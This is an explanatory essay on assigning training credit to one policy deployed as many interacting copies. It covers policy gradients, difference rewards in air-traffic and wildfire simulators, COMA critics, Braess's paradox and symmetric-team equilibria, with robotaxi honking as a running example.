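# Assigning credit to one policy for the emergent outcomes of its many copies

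## One policy, many copies: what has to be credited

In machine learning, credit assignment means working out which actions to reinforce for a given result. The problem is different when one trained model runs as many copies at once, such as cars in a fleet, traders in a market or agents on a shared software project. The copies interact, and together they can produce an outcome that no single copy produces and nobody chose. Preventing that outcome requires tracing it to the shared model, but a method that scores one agent at a time can miss it.

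A small example occurred in the summer of 2024 in a San Francisco car park that the robotaxi company Waymo had rented for its driverless cars to wait in at night. Each car had a safety function that sounded the horn when another vehicle reversed towards it. This prevents minor collisions on a street, but in a lot full of cars with the same function it led to what Heise's *Honking in parking lots at night* described as chain reactions. Government Technology's *Where are Waymo robotaxis honking at all hours of the night?* reported that the honking lasted up to an hour, started as early as 4 a.m. and got worse as more cars arrived. It began on 28 July, according to NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix*, and continued after at least two software updates.

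A policy is the rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. Here, it is a trained model whose parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) are fixed. A copy is one running instance of the policy, with its own observations and context. The hour of honking is a population-level outcome, meaning that it results from the copies' combined actions. The question is which feature of the policy produced the outcome, and how training or testing can find it.

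Unlike in the car park case, the feature often has no name. ABC7 Los Angeles' *LA neighborhood swamped with parked Waymos causing frustration among residents* (2026) reported complaints in June 2026 from residents of Westchester, in Los Angeles, that Waymo cars kept parking on their blocks at all hours and had turned quiet streets into staging areas. Testing one car would not have revealed this problem, since it would have shown only a parked car.

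Researchers have worked on this problem since at least 1999, when Wolpert and Tumer asked in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* which private rewards would produce a high score for the whole system if every agent were good at earning them. They observed that most sciences of large systems reason in the other direction, from the rules of the parts to the behaviour of the whole. Work on their question produced the difference reward, which rewards each agent for its effect on the system's score. Deep neural networks came into serious use in multi-agent learning around 2016. Parameter sharing trains many agents as copies of one network and pools their experience. *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games* (Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues, 2020) traces the method to papers from 2016 and 2017.

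Since about 2025, the copies have increasingly been language models. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, notes that AI companies now train models to work as sub-agents under an orchestrating agent. Anderson adds that a group may lack the safety properties of its members, and that companies rarely test groups in the evaluations they publish.

### Learning from reward

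In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes its environment, acts, and receives a number called the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) describes the agent's goal as choosing the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. The sum from a given moment onwards is called the return, and many methods discount it so that later rewards count for less. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of a chess program whose reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, every move of a won game therefore has a return of 1.

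A policy in this setting usually deals in probabilities: π(a | o) is the probability of action a after observation o. A policy-gradient method lets the agent act and then adjusts the parameters so that actions followed by a high return become more probable. Write θ for the parameters, J(θ) for the expected return and G for the return that actually followed. For a single decision the rule is

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | o) · G]

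The gradient, ∇, is the direction in which a change of parameters raises a quantity fastest, and E is an average over many runs. The factor ∇ log π(a | o) is the direction that makes the action just taken more likely. G sets how far to move that way, and a negative G reverses the move. The logarithm appears because the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. This lets us write the whole expression as an average, which we can estimate by letting the agent act. The same family of methods trains chatbots. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes sampling answers from a language model, rating them with a second model that predicts human preferences, and optimising the first model on the ratings.

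The estimate is noisy. Suppose every action in some situation earns a return between 99 and 101. The plain rule then raises the probability of whichever action the policy tries, good or bad, by nearly the same amount. The usual fix is to subtract a baseline b, typically the average return in that situation, and multiply by G − b instead of G. With b = 100, a return of 101 counts as +1 and a return of 99 as −1. Subtracting the baseline does not change the average gradient. Because the action probabilities sum to one, ∇ log π(a | o) averages to zero over the policy's own choices, and it still does when multiplied by any factor, such as b, that does not depend on the action.

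*An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses the term "credit assignment problem" for discovering which actions contributed to the return. For a chess player who wins after forty moves, this means working out which moves won the game, so credit is assigned over time within one run. A population of copies raises a different problem, because a thousand actions taken in the same second can contribute to one result. Separating a single copy's early moves from its late ones does not separate its contribution from that of the other 999. Both problems can arise at once. When the copies are identical, identifying the one responsible is of little use. If copy 17 caused a jam, any other copy would probably have done the same in its place, and the only thing to change is the policy.

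### The gradient of a shared policy

Suppose N copies run the policy π with the same parameters θ. Copy i observes oᵢ, takes action aᵢ and receives reward rᵢ. The global reward, one score for the whole population's result, is the sum of the individual rewards. Each copy chooses on the strength of its own observation, so the probability of the joint action is the product of the individual probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. Treating the population as one large agent and applying the policy-gradient rule gives

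∇J(θ) = E[(Σᵢ ∇ log π(aᵢ | oᵢ)) · (Σⱼ rⱼ)]

which multiplies out to

∇J(θ) = Σᵢ Σⱼ E[∇ log π(aᵢ | oᵢ) · rⱼ]

In runs of many steps, the return that copy j collects after the action replaces rⱼ, and the terms are also summed over the steps. *Breaking the mold* (2024) works through the two-agent case, which has four terms because each agent's value multiplies the log-probability gradients of both agents.

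The terms can be arranged in a square table with a row for each acting copy and a column for each copy's reward. The own-effect terms, which link a copy's action to its own reward, lie on the diagonal, where i = j. The cross-effect terms, which link a copy's action to another copy's reward, fill the rest of the table. A thousand copies have a thousand own-effect terms and 999,000 cross-effect terms. Many of the cross-effect terms may be zero, because if copy i's actions cannot affect rⱼ, then rⱼ acts as a baseline and cancels on average, leaving only the terms that represent interactions between copies.

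Now score each copy only on its own result. The sum shrinks to

Σᵢ E[∇ log π(aᵢ | oᵢ) · rᵢ]

and every cross-effect term has gone. Le and Ta (2026), in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, make the same observation about training on local rewards, which sets the gradient of one agent's return with respect to another agent's policy to zero. There is nothing exotic about such training. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Collaboration with Attention-Based Actor-Critic Policies* (2025) writes the gradient of a shared policy in just this form, with each agent's log-probability gradient multiplied by that agent's own return minus a baseline. A formula of this kind counts effects on others only if the designer has already written them into each agent's reward.

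Parameter sharing does not repair this by itself. The copy that causes the harm and the copy that is harmed are the same network, and the harmed copy's low reward does enter the pooled data. But that reward multiplies the harmed copy's own log-probability gradient, so the update discourages whatever that copy was doing at the time and leaves the action that caused the harm untouched.

Invented figures show the size of the omission. Say that a honk saves the honking car 1 unit of damage and costs every other car in the lot 0.1 units, by startling it into a stop. With five cars in the lot, the honk is worth 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 to the fleet. With 41 cars it is worth 1 − 4 = −3. Training on own results credits the honk with +1 in both lots, and would go on doing so in a lot of any size. (The neighbours' lost sleep is in none of these figures. Even the complete table covers only harms that somebody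 has put into a reward.)

Vadori and colleagues at J.P. Morgan show exactly how training each copy on its own reward changes a shared policy. Let V(π₁, π₂) be the expected reward of a randomly chosen copy that follows π₁ while all the others follow π₂. They prove that the pooled gradient is the gradient of V with respect to its first argument alone. Training in effect picks a random copy, improves its own reward while the others stay as they are, and then gives every copy the improved policy. It omits the gradient with respect to the second argument, which measures how a copy's reward changes when all the others change and contains precisely the cross-effect terms. Under certain conditions on the game, the process settles at a symmetric Nash equilibrium, a policy from which no copy could gain by departing alone. All the copies may still be worse off there than under some other common policy.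 That suits Vadori and colleagues, who want realistic simulations of markets, where participants do look after themselves, but it may well be a defect for the owner of a fleet.

The direct remedy is to give every copy the global reward. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) does this with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. Interchangeable agents share one network. In the football tests, each player's reward is the sum of all the players' individual rewards, so it still includes that player's effect on the others' rewards.

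One version of their method uses centralised training with decentralised execution. Training may draw on information about the whole population, for instance to compute a better baseline, but after training each agent acts only on its own observations, as *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) explains. The scheme does not determine whose reward counts, and a well-informed baseline cannot restore cross-effect terms that the reward leaves out.

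Keeping the terms adds noise. Each copy's log-probability gradient now multiplies N rewards, most of which the copy may have had no part in. The irrelevant terms cancel on average but not exactly in a finite sample, and the remaining noise grows with the population. Le and Ta found that a global reward worked well for small groups in a simulated coordination task and poorly for larger ones, while local rewards scaled better but risked miscoordination. Their own method is a compromise that credits agent j's action for agent i's reward only from the moment when the action could have affected i, directly or through a chain of other agents. In a benchmark where agents gather food, one version of PPO scored 0.89 with this filter, against 0.66 with local rewards and 0.68 with the global reward. On SMAClite, a combat benchmark, the filter brought no improvement. It also requires a usable map of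 which agents can influence which others, and Le and Ta acknowledge that an agent's local view may not contain enough information to construct one.

### Changing one copy and changing all of them

Besides its use in training, the table separates two quantities that are easy to confuse in testing. The one-copy effect is how the outcome would change if a single copy acted differently and the rest did not. The policy effect is how the outcome would change if the policy, and so every copy, were different. For a very small change in behaviour, the sum of one row of the table is the one-copy effect on the global reward, and the sum of the whole table is the policy effect.

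Statisticians use the same arithmetic for trials with interference, where treating one unit changes the outcomes of others. In *Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects under Interference*, Hu, Li and Wager (2021) define the average direct effect of a person's treatment on their own outcome and the average indirect effect on everyone else's outcomes. They prove that if an independent coin toss decides each person's treatment, the two effects add up to the effect of slightly raising everyone's probability of treatment. *Average versus expected causal effects under interference* (2026) restates this result as a derivative of the population's expected outcome.

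In one example from Hu and colleagues, farmers may attend a training session on insurance. Attending raises a farmer's chance of buying insurance by one amount, the direct effect. The chance also rises with the share of the farmer's friends who attend, by up to a second amount, the indirect effect. An evaluation that measures only how attending changes a farmer's own purchases misses the indirect effect, just as training only on each copy's own rewards misses the cross-effect terms.

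The separate effects add when the change is tiny because, if each copy changes its behaviour with a small probability ε, the chance that two given copies change together is about ε², which is negligible beside ε. The farmers' model is linear, so the effects also add for large changes, but this isn't guaranteed in most populations. A developer who releases a new version of a model changes every copy at once, so the effects of copies changing together matter. In the noisy lot, silencing any one car makes almost no difference to the neighbours. Testing every car this way, one at a time, could therefore suggest that the horn rule is harmless, even though silencing the whole fleet would stop the noise. The two effects can differ as greatly in the other direction, when a system can absorb an odd action from one car but crosses a threshold if the whole fleet acts that way. A trial that alters one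 copy in a running fleet measures the one-copy effect, but the decision whether to release a new version depends on the policy effect.

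## Air traffic control: rewarding each agent for the difference it makes

A difference reward gives an agent the global reward minus what the global reward would have been if that agent had taken a default action. This lets the agent learn from the one-copy effect. Tumer and Agogino (2007), in *Distributed Agent-Based Air Traffic Flow Management*, tested the idea on congestion over the United States, where there were more than 40,000 commercial flights a day and delays in 2005 totaled 322,272 hours.

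The tests ran in FACET, a simulator that NASA developed and the US Federal Aviation Administration uses. FACET takes a set of flight plans and calculates every aircraft's position over time. Tumer and Agogino placed the agents at "fixes", the points on the map that make up a flight plan, because there are so many aircraft that learning would be too slow if each one were an agent. An agent decides only how many miles apart aircraft must stay as they approach its fix. A wider spacing lets fewer aircraft through per hour, which reduces congestion downstream but delays the aircraft upstream.

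The global reward combines both effects:

G(z) = −((1 − α)B(z) + αC(z))

Here z is the full state of the system, including every agent's action, and α sets the balance between delay and congestion (0.5 in most runs). The delay penalty B counts the aircraft that remain in a sector of airspace after a set time and weights them by how late they are. The congestion penalty C applies once the number of aircraft in a sector reaches the official capacity, and each further aircraft raises it by about 35%. Ten aircraft flying into a half-empty sector add nothing to C, but may add a great deal if traffic from other fixes has already filled the sector.

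Each agent learned separately and observed nothing about the traffic. It kept a table of estimated rewards, one for each spacing it could choose. After each simulated run, the agent moved the estimate for the spacing it had used towards the reward it had received. It usually picked the spacing with the highest estimate, but a quarter of the time it picked at random to explore.

Tumer and Agogino gave these learners the global reward, the difference reward or one of two estimates of the difference reward that take less computation. For comparison, they also tested Monte Carlo estimation, which tries random settings and keeps the best. They describe it as a current industry approach. In the simpler test, 200 of 300 aircraft flew through one congested point within four hours. In a harder test, the other 100 flew through a second congested point in another part of the country. Difference rewards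 lowered congestion by up to 45% compared with the global reward and by up to 67% compared with Monte Carlo estimation, and their advantage held when the team grew from 20 agents to 50.

The global reward did badly because every agent received the same number. If one agent chose a spacing that eased congestion while several others made it worse, that agent's reward would still fall, and it would learn to value a good choice less.

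However, a difference reward measures each agent's contribution to whatever G the designer has written, so it cannot fix a badly chosen G. When Tumer and Agogino gave delay no weight, every method arrived at the same useless solution of demanding such wide spacing that no traffic got through.

A year later, in *Adaptive Management of Air Traffic Flow*, Tumer and Agogino tested two actions besides spacing, again with 300 aircraft but now with 40 agents. In one experiment the agents could hold aircraft on the ground for two or four hours, and in another they could reroute them. Difference rewards lowered congestion by up to 80% compared with the global reward and up to 85% compared with Monte Carlo estimation. The global reward performed particularly poorly with ground delays, where the value of an agent's choice depends heavily on what the others choose. For example, if every agent imposes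 the same delay, the same congestion occurs later.

### Why the difference reward works

Write z₋ᵢ for the actions of all the agents except i, and cᵢ for the default action of agent i. The difference reward is

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ, cᵢ)

Suppose that agent i switches from action a to action a′ while the others stay as they are. The subtracted term contains the default instead of the agent's action, so it is the same before and after the switch and cancels:

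Dᵢ(a′) − Dᵢ(a) = G(z₋ᵢ, a′) − G(z₋ᵢ, a)

The agent's reward therefore rises exactly when the global reward does, and by the same amount. In *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, Wolpert and Tumer (2002) call a reward factored if it always rises and falls with the global reward. Rewarding each agent with its own share of the total is not factored in general, even though the shares add up to G.

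The proof covers only the case where one agent changes its action and the others don't. Tumer and Wolpert note in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* that a point no agent can improve by itself may still not be a maximum, because several agents changing together might improve it. This matters for copies of one policy because a change to the policy affects all of them at once.

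The global reward is also factored, because it amounts to subtracting zero, which does not depend on the agent's action. The difference reward is preferable because it contains less noise. In the harder FACET test, a fix near one congested point has no influence on traffic at the other. Congestion at the distant point enters both G(z) and G(z₋ᵢ, cᵢ) and drops out of the difference, but if the agent learns from G, its reward still includes all of that congestion. Tumer and Wolpert measure this with learnability, the ratio of how strongly a reward responds to the agent's own action to how strongly it responds to other agents' actions. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* adds that the cancellation works well when the agent is a small part of the system, as one copy in a large fleet would be.

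Wolpert and Tumer call their version of the difference reward the wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as it would have been without him. In their experiments the default action is zero, which amounts to removing the agent. An action may also have later consequences, and the subtracted term must not depend on those either, so their theorem replaces everything the action affects, at every later time, with fixed values. The altered history need not be physically possible, so the designer doesn't have to simulate how events would have unfolded. The designer needs only the record of what happened, the formula for G, and a list of what the action affected, though that list may be hard to draw up.

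The aristocrat utility replaces the single default with an average over the agent's possible actions:

AUᵢ = G(z) − Σ_b π(b) G(z₋ᵢ, b)

where π(b) is the probability that the agent chooses b. It rewards an action for being better than the agent's usual behaviour. Under some simplifying assumptions, Tumer and Wolpert find that it has the highest learnability of all difference rewards. They tested both utilities on a puzzle in which each agent controls one faulty measuring device and decides whether to include it in a set, with the aim that the errors in the set cancel out. With 100 agents the aristocrat utility did best, while agents paid the global reward had difficulty learning. Its advantage over a simple search grew with the number of agents and reached a factor of 20 at 1,000. Only with the aristocrat utility did the agents make effective use of the extra devices.

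### Braess's paradox

Braess's paradox shows what the difference reward adds. A new road can make every driver's journey longer, even when each driver sensibly minimises their own travel time. In Wolpert and Tumer's example, two routes connect a pair of towns. Each route has one road that takes 10x when x drivers use it and one that takes 50 + x, and the two routes have these roads in opposite order. Six drivers split evenly between the routes, and each journey takes 30 + 53 = 83. A new link that takes 10 + x then joins the routes halfway, so a driver can use both 10x roads. Once no driver can gain by switching, two drivers are on each of the three possible paths and every journey takes 92.

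The first driver to switch to the shortcut has a cost of 30 + 11 + 40 = 81, which is 2 less than before. But this driver becomes the fourth car on the second 10x road, which adds 10 to the cost of each of the three drivers already there. The two drivers left on the old route save 1 each, so the total cost rises by 30 − 2 − 2 = 26. The driver receives +2 for the switch if it is rewarded for its own journey, and −26 if it has a difference reward.

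Wolpert and Tumer simulated the same problem with data packets in networks of five to eighteen routers. They compared routers that learned using a wonderful life utility with routers that always chose the lowest-cost path for their own packets. On the road network above, at a load of four, adding the new link raised the average cost per packet from 72.0 to 87.4 under lowest-cost routing, but only from 72.3 to 73.4 with the learning routers. At a load of one, where the link is useful, both methods took full advantage of it. Across the networks, average costs were up to 32% higher under lowest-cost routing than with the learning routers.

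The routers' learning algorithm was crude, so Wolpert and Tumer let a version that knew every load in the network make some of the routing decisions, as a stand-in for a better learner. Without this help, the learning routers did worse than shortest-path routing on the network with the most choices. The experiments are good evidence that the reward favors decisions that help the whole network, but weaker evidence that a simple learner can use it to find those decisions.

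### Replacing the simulator with a learned critic

Computing a difference reward requires the value of G in a situation that did not occur. FACET could be run again with one action changed, but many environments offer no such option. COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, was an influential answer. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, train a critic, a neural network that predicts the team's return Q(s, a) from the state s and the actions a of all the agents. The credit for agent i's action is then

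Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ_b π(b | oᵢ) Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, b))

This is the aristocrat utility with the critic's prediction in place of G. It needs no default action and no extra simulation. The critic takes the other agents' actions as input and outputs a value for every action agent i could have taken, so one pass through the network gives all the values needed for the sum.

The subtracted sum is a baseline, like the average return that a single learner subtracts, except that it also depends on what the other agents did. That does no harm. Once agent i has made its observation, it draws its action from π(· | oᵢ) whatever the others are choosing at that moment. For any baseline b that does not depend on agent i's action,

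E[∇ log π(aᵢ | oᵢ) · b] = E[b · Σₐ π(a | oᵢ) ∇ log π(a | oᵢ)] = E[b · ∇ Σₐ π(a | oᵢ)] = E[b · ∇1] = 0

The steps are the same as for an ordinary baseline, so the subtraction changes the noise in the estimate but not its average.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft. Each unit had its own agent, and all the agents shared one network. With five soldiers a side, COMA won 81% of battles. A version that subtracted the average value of the state, ignoring what the other agents had done, won 71%, and agents whose critics received information only about the agent's own surroundings won at most 63%.

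The proof covers errors in the baseline, but not in the first term. In COMA the critic supplies both, so a critic that misjudges the chosen action pushes the policy in the wrong direction. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) keeps the true reward in the first term and uses a learned network only for the part it subtracts. The paper also tests exact difference rewards. In a task where agents spread out over landmarks on a grid, the exact version learned well at every team size, while COMA did well with three agents but struggled with more. In a pursuit task with five or eight agents, COMA did worse than agents that learned independently from the shared reward.

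Castellini and colleagues also offer a proof that their method leaves the average gradient unchanged over runs of many steps, but this proof is less reliable than their single-step result. It treats the terms subtracted at later steps as independent of the agent's earlier action, although that action helps determine the later states. COMA avoids this problem because its critic predicts the whole remaining return.

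### Exact replay in a wildfire simulator

*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, November 2026) returned to exact simulation and used it to check a learned critic's credit directly. In its simulator, FLARE, fire spreads at random across a 64-by-64 grid while four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft fight it. All eight agents share one network. Each agent sees the part of the map around it, a coarse summary of the whole fire and its own type, but not where its teammates are. At every step, it chooses one of 20 combinations of a movement and a suppression method.

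FLARE can save its state at any moment, including that of its random number generator. To credit an agent, it replays a single step without that agent's suppression and measures how much more burns. Both versions must use the same random numbers. In one test, fresh random numbers made the variance of the credit 934 times larger, and nearly half of the credits were negative even though suppression in FLARE can never increase burning.

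Moghaddasi trained teams eight times with each of four kinds of feedback and tested every trained policy on the same 30 new fires. The burn score is the average time a cell burns, up to a cap, so lower is better.

| Feedback | Burn score |
|---|---|
| Difference reward by exact replay | 20.9% |
| Local reward for treating cells in or next to the fire | 24.7% |
| Shared reward | 26.6% |
| Credit from a COMA-style critic | 27.0% |

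The difference reward beat each of the other three in all eight paired runs. The local reward credits work near the fire whether or not it saves anything, and credits it twice when two agents treat the same cell. The difference reward credits neither agent in that case, since removing one of them changes nothing. It also kept its lead when the rules were changed so that ground crews had to refill their water and could start firebreaks from burned ground. It scored 11.3%, compared with 17.5% for the local reward and 21.2% for the shared reward.

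Moghaddasi examined four trained critics that did well on the usual check. Their predictions accounted for over 90% of the variation in the team's return. But the credit they gave to single actions was 9 to 42 times larger than the credit measured by replaying each action to the end of the fire. Most of the variation in return comes from the fire itself, so a critic can predict the return well while estimating the effect of one agent's choice poorly. The critics also ranked the 20 actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, as they had before any training.

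This does not fully explain why the critic trained poor policies. The training method rescales credit, so an error in its overall size may not matter. The critic may also have ranked the actions in the wrong order, but the estimates were too noisy to tell, even with 256 replays per action. Half of the policies trained with the critic had also become stuck, but removing the cause did not improve the scores. Although exact replay had an advantage, it did not necessarily find the best strategy. In a test under earlier rules, a simple scripted plan with a full view of the fire beat it in two of five scenarios.

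### The default action and the cost of simulation

Any fixed default gives an aligned reward, but the choice of default affects what the reward measures. If a robotaxi is in a traffic jam, removing it from the road measures the harm of its presence, while replacing its last manoeuvre with an ordinary stop measures the harm of the manoeuvre. Only the second measurement is much use for correcting the manoeuvre. The default also affects how noisy the reward is, though Wolpert and Tumer report that, within wide ranges, it did not determine whether their method beat the global reward. In FLARE, Moghaddasi compared deleting an agent's suppression, replacing its action with the same movement alone, and making it stand still, and the immediate credit was identical in all 256 cases.

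The harder problem is the amount of computation. With 20 agents, calculating the difference reward in full takes 21 runs of FACET for every learning step, one for what happened and one for each agent's default. With 1,000 agents it would take 1,001. Tumer and Agogino measured how this affects performance when simulator time is limited, using the test with two congested points and 20 agents. Scores closer to zero are better.

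| Reward | Simulator runs | Learning steps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference reward, in full | 44,100 | 2,100 | −219.9 |
| Difference reward, in full | 2,100 | 100 | −277.0 |
| Difference reward, better estimate | 2,100 | 2,100 | −232.5 |
| Global reward | 2,100 | 2,100 | −412.6 |
| Monte Carlo estimation | 2,100 | 2,100 | −639.0 |

The estimate comes close to the full calculation with about a twentieth of the computation. This is possible because FACET takes seconds to count the aircraft in each sector, but turning the counts into penalties takes microseconds. Each agent keeps a running average of the counts that followed each spacing it has tried. To estimate what would have happened under the default, it takes the actual counts, subtracts the average for the spacing it chose and adds the average for the default. It then applies the penalty formula to the result. Because the agents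 choose independently, the others' contributions to the two averages roughly cancel. The shortcut suits a population whose members mostly add to a common total, such as a count of aircraft, and would be less reliable where they react to one another.

FLARE keeps the cost down in a different way, by replaying only one step. The price is that a firebreak earns no credit for the fire it stops later. Both methods also depend on a simulator that somebody can restart with one action changed, which a real street or market does not allow. (Teams of language models are a partial exception, because their text can be saved and continued differently.)

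### When the agents are copies

Tumer and Agogino's agents each learned from their own table. When the agents are copies of one policy, as in COMA and FLARE, each copy's difference reward multiplies its own log-probability gradient, and training adds the results:

Σᵢ E[∇ log π(aᵢ | oᵢ) · Dᵢ]

For a single decision, the subtracted terms average to zero by the argument above, leaving the complete gradient of the shared policy. This gradient includes every cross-effect term because Dᵢ counts copy i's effect on the rewards of all the others. A designer can therefore reduce noise in the signal without ignoring the other copies. This holds for small changes to the policy. Each Dᵢ still measures only what one copy would change alone, which can be misleading near a threshold, as a later case with automated cars shows.

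Sharing also changes the amount of noise to remove. In a simple example, N agents each choose +1 or −1 with equal probability, and G is the sum of their choices, so every agent should learn to choose +1 more often. We scale the policy's parameter so that ∇ log π(aᵢ) equals aᵢ, and we call the average of a gradient estimate its signal and the standard deviation its noise.

A separate learner that receives the global reward estimates its gradient from one run as

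aᵢ · G = 1 + Σⱼ≠ᵢ aᵢaⱼ

The signal is 1. The other N − 1 terms are each +1 or −1 at random, so the noise is √(N − 1), which is about 32 times the signal for 1,000 agents.

Copies of one policy pool their estimates, which gives

(Σᵢ aᵢ) · G = G²

This has an average of N and a standard deviation of √(2N(N − 1)), so the noise is about 1.4 times the signal however large the population is. A larger population adds more irrelevant terms, but it also has more copies learning the same thing.

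If the difference reward's default is to remove the agent, Dᵢ equals aᵢ. Each copy's estimate is then aᵢ · aᵢ = 1 in every run, so it has no noise and one run is enough. With the global reward and 1,000 agents, a separate learner would have to average about 100,000 runs to bring the noise down to a tenth of the signal, and a shared policy would have to average about 200.

In real populations, the effect of one agent's action can depend on what the others do, in which case some noise remains even in a difference reward. Copies can also be in different situations, whereas the example puts them all in the same one. Suppose only ten of the 1,000 copies are in a given situation, and a separate parameter determines the policy's behaviour there. Under the global reward, the noise in that parameter's gradient is then about 10 times the signal. With only one copy in that situation, the ratio returns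 to 32. A shared policy therefore gains most from difference rewards in situations that few of its copies meet.

In the ground-delay experiment, the agents had to settle on different delays so that the aircraft would not all arrive together. Separate learners can do this because each has its own table and can learn to favour a different delay. Copies of one policy that observe the same thing all choose a delay using the same probabilities, so no reward, however well it assigns credit, can make one copy favour two hours while another favours four.

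## Two identical taxis: what copies with shared parameters can and cannot learn

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, study this limit in a game with two identical self-driving taxis. One group of people needs to go home and another needs to go to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis split up and serve both groups, and 1 if they both drive to the same group. The payoff is common, meaning both taxis receive the same number, so neither has a reason to compete.

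Two separate policies solve the game easily, with one taxi always serving the first group and the other always serving the second. Parameter sharing rules this out, since both taxis then choose the work trip with the same probability p. The taxis split up with probability 2p(1 − p), so the expected payoff is

U(p) = 1 + 2p(1 − p)

A policy that always makes the same trip earns 1. The expected payoff peaks at 1.5 when p = 1/2, so that each taxi chooses its trip by tossing a fair coin. This is the symmetric optimum, the best result reachable when every copy must follow the same policy. While the taxis observe the same thing and cannot communicate, no training method or reward can raise the expected payoff from 1.5 to the 2 they would earn by always making different trips.

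### Why changing one copy does not help

Suppose the taxis' owner tries to improve on 1.5 by retraining one of them. This can't work. While one taxi tosses a coin, the other ends up at a different group half the time whatever it does. Emmons and colleagues prove that the same holds for every common-payoff game with interchangeable players. Write U(π₁, …, π_N) for the expected payoff when copy i follows policy πᵢ. Suppose π* is a local optimum among shared policies:

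U(π, …, π) ≤ U(π*, …, π*) for every π close to π*

Then

U(π′, π*, …, π*) ≤ U(π*, …, π*) for every π′

The second line means that π* is a Nash equilibrium. The theorem's only assumption is that small changes by all the copies at once do not help, and it follows that no change by one copy helps, however large.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose π* is a local optimum, but one of ten copies could raise the payoff by switching to some action a. Now let all ten follow π*, except that each switches to a with a probability of 0.1%. The chance that exactly one copy switches is about 1 in 100, and on average that raises the payoff. The chance that two or more switch is about 1 in 22,000, and the result may be terrible. As the switching probability shrinks, joint switches become ever rarer relative to single ones, so below some probability the expected gain from single switches outweighs any expected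 loss from joint ones. A shared policy arbitrarily close to π* is therefore better than π*, which contradicts the assumption that π* is a local optimum.

But a shared policy can be a Nash equilibrium without being the best one. In another version of the game, both groups are so large that each needs both taxis, and the payoff is 1 if the taxis go to the same place and 0 if they split up. Tossing coins is still a Nash equilibrium, but it is the worst shared policy.

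Emmons and colleagues conclude that once a shared policy has reached a local optimum, a developer will gain nothing by freeing one agent's parameters and training it further. To improve the outcome, the developer has to change at least two agents. The result also holds approximately when the model of the game is slightly wrong. If the players' true payoffs differ from the common payoff by at most ε, no copy can gain more than 2ε by changing its policy alone. However, the proof requires a policy that can move a little probability onto any single action. A policy that draws a steering angle from a bell curve cannot do this, because shifting the curve changes the probability of every angle.

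A local optimum may also perform much worse than the best shared policy. In tests on small generated games, single runs of two search methods found the best known solution between 24% and 93% of the time, though the best of ten runs found it at least 87% of the time. A fast general method is unlikely. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that finding an equilibrium of this kind in a team game is exactly as hard as the general problem that gradient descent addresses. *The Complexity of Symmetric Bimatrix Games with Common Payoffs* (2024) proves that this holds even with two players, if the answer has to be very precise.

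According to Emmons and colleagues, perhaps the closest earlier work is a 1997 paper by Piccione and Rubinstein about a driver who should leave a motorway at the second exit but cannot tell the exits apart or remember passing one. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second 4, and driving on to the end 1. Always leaving therefore earns 0 and never leaving earns 1, but driving on with probability 2/3 at each exit earns 4/3 on average. The driver at two exits is in the same position as two copies at one junction, because a single rule has to serve for both decisions. Piccione and Rubinstein found that the best such rule is a kind of equilibrium between the driver's own decision points.

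### When several copies change together

The theorem does not cover changes by two or more copies at once. Let one taxi choose the work trip with probability 1/2 + x and the other with probability 1/2 + y. The expected payoff works out at

U = 1.5 − 2xy

If only one taxi changes, either x or y is zero and the payoff stays at 1.5. The payoff falls if both lean the same way, since xy is then positive, and rises if they lean in opposite directions, reaching 2 at x = 1/2, y = −1/2. The symmetric optimum is unstable because once one taxi leans slightly towards work, the other does best by always choosing home.

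Emmons and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally, except in games with certain exact ties. Small joint changes that make the copies' policies differ can improve on a locally optimal shared policy if it randomises, but not if it is deterministic.

Their example with ten robots is a stable case. Each robot chooses a, b or c. The payoff is 1 if all ten choose a, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the rest choose c, and 0 otherwise. Copies aiming for the higher payoff do best by choosing b a tenth of the time and c otherwise, but this succeeds only about 39% of the time. The best shared policy is therefore always to choose a. Small joint changes to this policy lower the expected payoff, and even if nine robots switched to the better plan, the payoff would be 0 if the tenth still chose a.

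To estimate how common instability is, Emmons and colleagues generated 100 games for each combination of two to five players and two to five actions. When the payoffs were random, the best shared policy they found was unstable in 36% to 60% of the games, depending on the number of players and actions. It was never unstable in coordination games, where players earn the most when they all choose the same action. These results suggest that stability depends on whether a task rewards copies for acting alike, but the percentages don't predict how often real deployments will be unstable, because real deployments are not random games.

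Instability can sharply reduce the payoff if copies keep learning separately. In the unstable games, Emmons and colleagues altered the players' payoffs by a tiny amount, chosen to do the most damage, and let every player switch to its best response simultaneously. The average payoff fell by 56% to 90%. For example, if each taxi comes to slightly prefer the home trip while it expects the other to toss a coin, both drive to the home group every time and the payoff drops from 1.5 to 1.

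### How the loss grows with the number of agents

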